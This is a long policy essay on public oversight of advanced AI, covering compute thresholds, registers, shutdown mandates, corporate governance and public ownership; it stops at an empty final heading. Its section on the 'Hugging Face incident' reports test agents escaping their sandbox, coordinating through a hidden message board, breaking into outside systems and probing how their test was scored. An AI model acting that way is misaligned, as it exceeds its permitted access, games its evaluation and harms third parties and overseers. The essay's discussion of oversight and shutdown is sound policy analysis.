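# Public oversight of artificial general intelligence: registers, shutdown mandates and expert councils

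## What public oversight of AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Public oversight of AGI means a public authority's powers to know about, judge, constrain or stop AI that a company owns and runs. The companies that build the most capable systems now decide nearly everything about them, including what to train, how to test it, whether to release it and when to switch it off. Proposals for public oversight would move some of those decisions to governments. The most common proposals would have governments keep official registers of advanced AI, require companies to be able to shut systems down when a public authority orders it, and set up standing councils of experts.

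### Models, weights and agents

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that developers set these numbers through training rather than writing them by hand. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model scores better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. For the largest models, this takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A developer therefore cannot recall an open-weight model, which is one whose weights it has published for download.

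Running a trained model is called inference. One set of weights can run as thousands of copies at once, each doing a different task. An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software carries out what the model proposes, such as running a program or opening a web page, and feeds back the result, and the model then proposes the next step. This software can affect a model's performance considerably. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments when the testers used their standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The model was the same in both tests, which is a problem for any rule that regulates only the model.

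The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. At the end of 2026, the strongest ones available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Developers also use models inside the company, before release or with no release planned, which is called internal deployment. It is easy to overlook because it involves no product or customers, but the model can still write code, run experiments and act on the company's networks.

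### Why laws use proxies

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this in ten areas, worth 10% each, using tests that psychologists developed for people. GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Under his definition, a highly capable model that needs a person to approve every step would not qualify, because it lacks autonomy.

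The disagreement became prominent in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of Astra that it was "not unreasonable" to feel the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected the replies. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. A legal duty that began "when a company achieves AGI" would therefore take effect only when the company agreed that it had.

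Legislators have mostly avoided the term AGI and regulated AI by measurable criteria, usually training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and reserves some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to the California State Assembly. As computing gets cheaper, a model needs more of it to reach a fixed cost threshold, even if the law doesn't change.

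Compute is a useful trigger for oversight because it can be measured and detected, suppliers can withhold it, and few companies make the chips, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so an authority can step in early. Tests of what a model can do come later and catch only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives this as the main reason for not making such tests the primary trigger.

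Compute thresholds are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because compute is only an input. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Both conditions are weakening. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A developer can also make up for a smaller model by using more compute for inference, letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that an ability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in a model that works this way, which is a hundredth of the compute and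 a tenth of the European threshold. Ansari still regards thresholds as a useful first screen, and that seems right, because they are an easy way to choose which developers to look at.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had weaker safeguards than its products, and the test environment was meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports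 that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating on their tasks by looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI set off its own investigation on 19 July, and two days later the company publicly said its models were responsible. It called the episode a "warning shot", quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs.

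Some of the proposals were older than the incident. In May the British MP Alex Sobel had backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to let the US Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI came forward. The bill's sponsors cited the incident in their announcement of 23 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). By then six other members of Congress had a separate bill to require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits.

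The model in question had no users outside OpenAI, and the hard questions of oversight are easiest to see in such cases. Suppose a company has trained a model that can do most research work. It reads the literature, proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts the results. The company does not release the model but runs thousands of copies on its own machines, and many of these copies help design the next model. Outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them. Later sections return to this case.

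The hypothetical model is not far-fetched. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society relays OpenAI's account that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then helped to formalise and check it. Whether the hypothetical model is AGI depends on the definition. It might pass OpenAI's economic test. But if it cannot store what it learns from one week to the next, it cannot score above 90% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, however good its research. The legal proxies are no more reliable, since a company that got the same ability from a smaller model and more inference could stay below every threshold.

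### Degrees of public control

Governments can have more or less power over such a model. Much of the existing oversight is voluntary, so it does not amount to control. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, have agreed to show new AI tools to the US authorities before release, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports. Companies can withdraw from such an agreement, and it does not cover models they never plan to release.

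The lightest legal duty is disclosure, which requires the company to publish or file certain information. SB 53 is largely a disclosure law. It also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. In the hypothetical case, a California official would receive a summary written by the company.

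Registration goes further than disclosure. The authority keeps an official list, decides what each entry must contain and requires those responsible to keep it current. The practical advantage is that a missing entry is itself an offence, so if inspectors or a whistleblower find an unlisted model, the authority can act without first proving that it is dangerous.

Under both duties the authority depends on what the company reports. Inspection is a statutory right to enter and look, so an inspector does not depend on being invited. METR's work at OpenAI shows how far invited access falls short of this. METR describes the access as generous. Three researchers spent six days on the premises, saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could strike non-public information from the published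 report, and its handling of the incident was out of scope. METR also admits that, while drafting, it was aware it might deter other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls.

Licensing requires a company to get the authority's approval before it proceeds, whereas the measures described so far let it proceed unless someone objects. Much depends on which activity the legislature requires a licence for. A licence for training, or for internal use above some scale, would cover the hypothetical model, but a licence for release would not.

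The power to stop is the authority's right to order that a model stop running, training or acting. It ranks above licensing in this order because it interrupts work already under way, which could seriously harm people who rely on that work. A government can hold this power without licensing anything. Public ownership is at the far end of the order, where a state or group of states owns or runs the project and so manages it directly instead of overseeing it from outside.

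### What each instrument is for

A register would let a public authority know that the unreleased research model exists, who holds its weights, where it runs and who is responsible for it. Registering the model does not stop anyone from developing or running it, and does not show whether it is safe.

A shutdown mandate lets the authority stop a model. The popular name "kill switch" blurs its two parts: the shutdown capability, which is the tested technical means of halting a model, and the shutdown order, which is the legal command to use it. Either can exist without the other. OpenAI (2026) reported in a 28 July update that after the Hugging Face incident it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It had the capability and used it without an order. It would be worse if a company received a valid order but had never practised carrying one out.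 TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, told Computer Weekly that "you can't shut down what you never saw", so a mandate also depends on the authority knowing what there is to stop.

An expert council helps the authority decide whether to believe a company's risk assessment. Few officials are equipped to do that for a model that outperforms most researchers. OpenAI's own record shows the practical need for this help, because the company had relevant information six weeks before the break-in but did not understand what it meant. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what was going on, and the tests resumed.

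Such judgements also have to be made in time. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A council of outside specialists will not convene that quickly, so whoever is on duty will make the decision. The council can settle beforehand what counts as grounds for stopping and review the decision afterwards.

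## The argument for public control over corporate control, premise by premise

The case for moving some decisions about advanced AI from companies to a public authority has four premises:

1. Developers' decisions put people at risk who have no say in them.
2. Competition and limited liability lead companies to take more risk than the public would accept.
3. The companies' own governance does not correct this.
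4. Public authorities can do better.

Someone can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because a government that decides badly would leave people no safer. Much of the opposition in Washington makes this argument. The premises also support some powers better than others, since a register is much easier to justify than a licence.

### Risk without consent

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, defends the first premise by comparing two documents. One is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company gave about 30% of the text to risks, including catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents, but treated them all as possible costs to itself. The other is a register of AI harms, with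 103 entries, that Chakravorti compiled with Oxfam. The people in it bore the harm "mostly without consent or return". They include a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content, a Polish doctor whose skills faded from relying on an algorithm, and a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged.

These cases show that AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk, but they are a weak basis for controlling AGI in particular. None of the three involves a model that escaped its developer's control, and the Dutch algorithm belonged to a public tax authority. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence, because the victim had no part in OpenAI's test. Anthropic itself warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Investors can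 respond by not buying the shares, but nobody else has an equivalent choice.

Critics can answer that no industry meets this standard. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and a society that required everyone's consent would have to ban driving. People also have some say through their legislatures, which could restrain AI companies and have mostly chosen not to.

Driving is a good comparison, and it supports the premise. Pedestrians cannot each consent to the risk, so the public sets speed limits, licenses drivers and requires them to carry insurance. *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), by the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield, makes a similar point about markets. States register companies, workers and even hot dog carts, and at that time they registered almost everything except frontier models. The lack of consent justifies some public rules. How strict they should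 be depends on how far companies' own incentives already protect everyone else.

### Why a company would accept too much risk

Suppose that releasing a model would gain its developer $50 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, a little under a tenth of the world's annual economic output. The expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. That is twice the developer's gain, so if nobody else benefits, the release has a negative expected value for the world.

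The developer's shareholders, however, have limited liability, so they can lose only the value of their shares. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of $10 billion, and the release looks well worth making to them. The other $90 billion of expected loss is an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders.

| | The company | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
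| Gain from release | $50bn | $50bn |
| Loss if disaster happens | $1,000bn | $10,000bn |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $10bn | $100bn |
| Expected result | +$40bn | −$50bn |
| Chance of disaster above which release stops paying | 5% | 0.5% |

A company that serves its shareholders faithfully will release a model that it ought to hold back if the chance of disaster is between 0.5% and 5%, even if it fully understands the danger and means no harm. These figures are invented, and nobody can reliably measure the chance that a given model causes a catastrophe. But a range like this exists whenever the possible harm exceeds what the company can lose.

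One alternative to a regulator is to make companies pay for the damage they do. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises him, argued in September 2026 that product liability should discipline AI, rather than an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December. Sacks has a good case for harms that a company could afford. If the worst outcome were $500 billion in damage and courts really made the company pay, it would count the full expected loss of $5 billion and have reason to be careful without any regulator.

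Liability works much less well for larger harms, because a court cannot collect $10 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. The money available to victims may be far less than the company's market value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a review of the company's prospectus, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Victims of a catastrophe would have to compete with suppliers for the remaining money. A company that expects a government rescue has even less to lose. Sacks wrote in late 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, but weeks later wrote that a reversal of AI investment "would risk recession", as Michigan Public (2025) reported, so companies could reasonably doubt that the government would let them fail.

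Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of disaster by testing for another six months. That would cut everyone's expected loss by $50 billion, but the company's by only $5 billion. If a rival would take a fifth of the company's gain in the meantime, waiting costs the company $10 billion, so it releases now. Its customers would lose much less from the delay, because they could buy from the rival. In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. In their statement, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

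The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that it leaves out the gains to everyone outside the company. Customers pay less for a model than it is worth to them, and people who never use it may benefit from a drug it helps to discover. If the company keeps only a fifth of the total benefit, the total is $250 billion, and a release that looked like a $50 billion loss becomes a $150 billion gain. A company can also be too cautious. If a model would earn its developer $5 billion and bring others $200 billion, at the same 1% risk, the company would hold it back, even though releasing it would produce a net gain of $105 billion for society as a whole.

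This objection correctly rules out the simple claim that companies always release too much. But the company ignores most of the benefit as well as most of the harm, so its decision is right for everyone only by coincidence. With total benefits of $250 billion, release makes sense for everyone only if the chance of disaster is below 2.5%. The company would still release at 4%, when the expected loss is $400 billion. Waiting also postpones most of the benefits without destroying them. The extra six months of testing would be worthwhile for everyone if the delay cost less than $50 billion, a fifth of the total benefit.

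### How much risk the public would accept

Several American polls from autumn 2026 bear on this. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

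A poll question about safety is more informative when it mentions a drawback, because almost anyone will support safety that has none. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Support would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned falling behind China or waiting longer for new medicines. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more.

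Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternatives offered. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll for Politico in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 47% preferred to slow down and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same preference for slowing over stopping. Opposition is stronger when the question concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it.

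The polls support the claim that companies are moving faster than most Americans would like. They are weaker evidence about how much risk people would accept, because these questions did not ask people to weigh a stated chance of disaster against stated benefits. In Navigator Research's October poll, only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025, while 61% named inflation and the cost of living. People also worry about different dangers. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing it. A shutdown order against a developer's runaway model would do little to address the first group's worry if the misuse involved a copy of an open-weight model.

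### Company rules, boards and trusts

AI companies have tried to restrain themselves, but some of their leaders doubt that this is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on American television in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves (Fortune, 2026). The most common tool for self-regulation is the safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the safeguards each would require. Under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

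Such a document lets staff and outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. But the company chooses the thresholds and can revise them. Even a framework with careful tests can leave the final decision to someone whose company would bear only a tenth of the expected harm, as in the example above.

Some companies have therefore given independent directors power over the executives. OpenAI's history suggests that this power can be limited in practice. On 17 November 2023 its board, which then belonged to a non-profit, dismissed Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A few weeks later, Hadfield cited the journalist Ezra Klein's lesson that a non-profit board is a paper tiger when billions of dollars are on the other side. The episode is weaker evidence against such boards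 than it seems, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety. Staff and investors might have reacted differently if the directors had told them that a model was dangerous.

The non-profit's powers have been clearer since OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI set out these powers in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so one of the firmest internal checks at any AI company is partly due to a public official. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's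 board, and Aprill thought it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which helps. Even so, the committee's power to halt releases does not clearly cover a research model that the company keeps for its own use.

Anthropic's safeguards lie more in its ownership. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. When the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the seven co-founders kept control of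 most other votes through a single special share that carries 50.1% of the total and lets them elect the other three directors. Lichtenberg notes that public shareholders generally cannot change the outcome of any vote, however many shares they own.

This arrangement does prevent an investor who wants faster and riskier releases from voting out the board. Anthropic's legal form also shields directors from lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report.

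The trust's majority is less secure than it appears. 凤凰网 explains that one of the trust's four directors holds a designated seat. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. If the employees side with the founders, the trust would have three directors it chose freely, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check every condition.

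The trustees' expertise is another weakness. The four serving in October were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they are better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. It is also unclear whether the trustees or the directors they elect would decide what to do about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule that sends such decisions to the board.

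Votes are only one source of pressure on Anthropic. The company also has to earn enough to pay for its compute, and according to Mowshowitz it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does.

Competition law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing development. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide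 and allege an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

The plaintiffs may not succeed, since executives who publicly endorse an essay have not necessarily made an agreement. But the prospect of such suits is enough to deter detailed talks about who will slow down, by how much and how the others will verify it. Amodei had anticipated this and asked the US government to mediate the discussions "or at least enable" them. Joint restraint would then depend on a public decision. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objected to leaving safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies, which amounts to an argument for public rules.

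Defenders of self-governance point out that developers know their models best. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks said in September that safety is up to developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs argued that companies are the best place for controls because the state could hardly police criminal uses of AI from outside without watching how everyone uses it.

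These are good reasons to leave day-to-day safety with developers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away its research model without waiting for an order, and an official would have needed the company's help to do the same. But knowing about a risk does not give a company a reason to pay to reduce it when others would suffer most of the harm. Mike Litvinenko, who runs the technology company Eximion, told TechRound that companies need their own emergency stop, but that leaving the formal power with them means trusting institutions that profit from moving fastest. Self-governance is most likely to fail when safety would mean losing a large market to a rival, and Anthropic's preference for moving only with the rest of the industry suggests that its leaders agree.

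### Whether public authorities would do better

The White House has doubted this throughout the autumn. In September Trump said that AI needed no regulation, a view Noah (2026) attacks in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. Amodei again asked Congress to regulate frontier companies, but his proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. There are several kinds of objection to public control, and some apply much more to certain powers than to others.

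Officials know far less about frontier models than developers do. Hadfield found it stunning in 2023 that governments could not see what companies were building, and proposed that they begin by collecting confidential reports so that the agency receiving them could build expertise. This ignorance is a serious handicap, but an authority can make a better decision than the company without knowing as much. The release with $250 billion in total benefits, for example, is worth making only if the chance of disaster is below 2.5%. If the true chance is 4%, a developer that knows this exactly will still release the model, while an official who underestimates it by a third will refuse. But if the true chance is 1%, an official who overestimates it threefold will block a release worth $150 billion. Public control therefore leads to better decisions only if officials' errors are smaller than the distortion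 in the company's incentives.

Officials also have incentives. They take the blame for a disaster they allowed, but seldom for a medicine that arrived two years late because they refused a licence. Such lost innovation is hard to measure because nobody knows which products would have existed. The risk of losing it is a strong objection to requiring permission for every new model, but a weak one to a register or a duty to maintain a working shutdown capability, which delay a release only slightly if a company prepares in advance.

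Regulatory capture, in which an industry or its biggest companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them, is the objection most closely associated with Sacks. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The worry is reasonable, because an audit that is a minor burden for a company with thousands of employees can ruin one with twenty. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", and Amodei published a long rebuttal. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys". People outside the political right are also suspicious of the large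 companies. Noah, for example, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

Whether the charge of capture holds depends on who has to comply. A licence for every AI developer would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, but the duties that California's SB 53 reserves for large developers fall on Anthropic and spare the startups that Sacks wants to protect. Companies can also use their influence to prevent rules altogether. In May 2026 technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI that much of his own movement would have welcomed, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The risk of capture is a good reason to limit a regulator's discretion and make it publish its reasons, but not to do without a regulator, because companies that can capture an agency can also lobby a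 president.

Political abuse is a more troubling objection because there is a recent example. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons, the department tried to blacklist the company under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. TechRound reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation against the company's speech. A government that misused a procurement law in this way might also misuse a power to switch models off. Courts can restrain such conduct, as the judge's finding shows, and Litvinenko would give the shutdown power only to a body with technical capacity, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. But a company could lose many of its customers before a judge lifted an unjustified order. The danger of concentrated power is greater still if a state runs the AI project itself.

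Rivalry with China is the objection that American officials raise most readily. Sacks warned in January 2026 that pessimism about AI could make the US lose the race, according to Fortune. If rules delay American models while Chinese developers carry on, the same danger may come from China instead, and the US would have less influence over it. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind, so a few weeks of extra testing would preserve most of the American lead, while a pause of several years would probably end it. Hadfield suggests that countries could also bar unregistered models from their markets, which would put pressure on foreign developers that want to sell there. That would not affect a Chinese laboratory that keeps its best model for internal research or works for the Chinese military.

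Most Americans want more regulation, but they have little confidence in the people who might provide it. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle it well. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in company leaders. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts outside government and industry. A new federal agency came next with 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%. However, independent experts can give companies orders only if a legislature empowers them, which would make them part of the public authority that many respondents distrust.

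## Public ownership as an alternative to regulation

A regulator has to persuade or compel a company whose interests differ from the public's. Public ownership would avoid this by making the state a full or partial owner. The idea gained prominent backers in 2026. In June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said he had spent six months warning other executives that the government would nationalise their companies.

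### Forms of public ownership

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. It covers arrangements that put quite different people in charge of a model.

| Arrangement | Who runs the most capable models | What private developers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The state, through companies it has taken over | Whatever the state leaves to them |
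| Single state-directed project | Officials, or contractors under their direction | Frontier work only inside the project |
| Multinational laboratory | A body that several states own | Work below an agreed limit |
| Public AI | The state runs its own models and companies run theirs | Carry on |
| Equity stake | The company, with the state as a shareholder | Carry on |
| Emergency direction | The company, under a government order | Carry on, apart from the order |

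The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation in October 2026. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, make nationalisation conditional on investors turning the two companies down. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November, so for now that company does not meet the condition.

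A state that takes over a company may not acquire its abilities. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers have never written down. If enough of them resigned, the government would own a working model but struggle to build the next one.

A government could direct an AGI project without taking over any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how it could do so under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government directed most of the advanced chips to its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the companies stayed private. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without action by Congress or the courts.

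Public AI is much less drastic. In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, proposed that the US build its own chips, data centres and applications alongside private industry, and regulate that industry like a utility (described in Lockwood, 2024, *A critique of the call for public AI*). Under public AI alone, a company could keep running thousands of copies of an unreleased research model.

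### Equity stakes and emergency powers

Senator Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call (2026). The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, notes that companies would have to pay in newly issued shares. To give the public half the company, a firm with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving each existing owner's stake. If it issued only 50, the public would own a third.

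The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. An independent commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the American people. The president would nominate the commission's seven members and the Senate would confirm them, Columbia Gorge News reports.

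Owning half of a company's shares may not bring half the votes. Anthropic's founders, for example, would keep their special share, so half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes unless the law overrode that arrangement. Shareholder voting is also poorly suited to managing safety, because shareholders choose directors and approve large transactions but seldom decide whether a particular training run should continue.

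OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a much smaller stake, with each of the leading AI companies giving the government 5%. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, points out the conflict of interest in the government owning part of what it regulates. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion, and a safety order that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the Treasury $5 billion on paper. With a 50% stake, the loss would be $50 billion. Voters would also be affected, because Sanders's fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

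Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the AI companies want a state shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Defenders of public equity, such as Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook its "civic dividends". Their case for sharing profits is reasonable, but a public stake looks like a weak way to make models safer and may be counterproductive.

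A government can also use emergency powers to direct a company without owning it. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, before it labelled the company a supply chain risk. jhallard notes that it is still unclear how the act could have applied. Even so, the threat gave the government some of the leverage an owner has, without a purchase, a vote in Congress or any duty to run the company well.

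### The Multinational AGI Consortium

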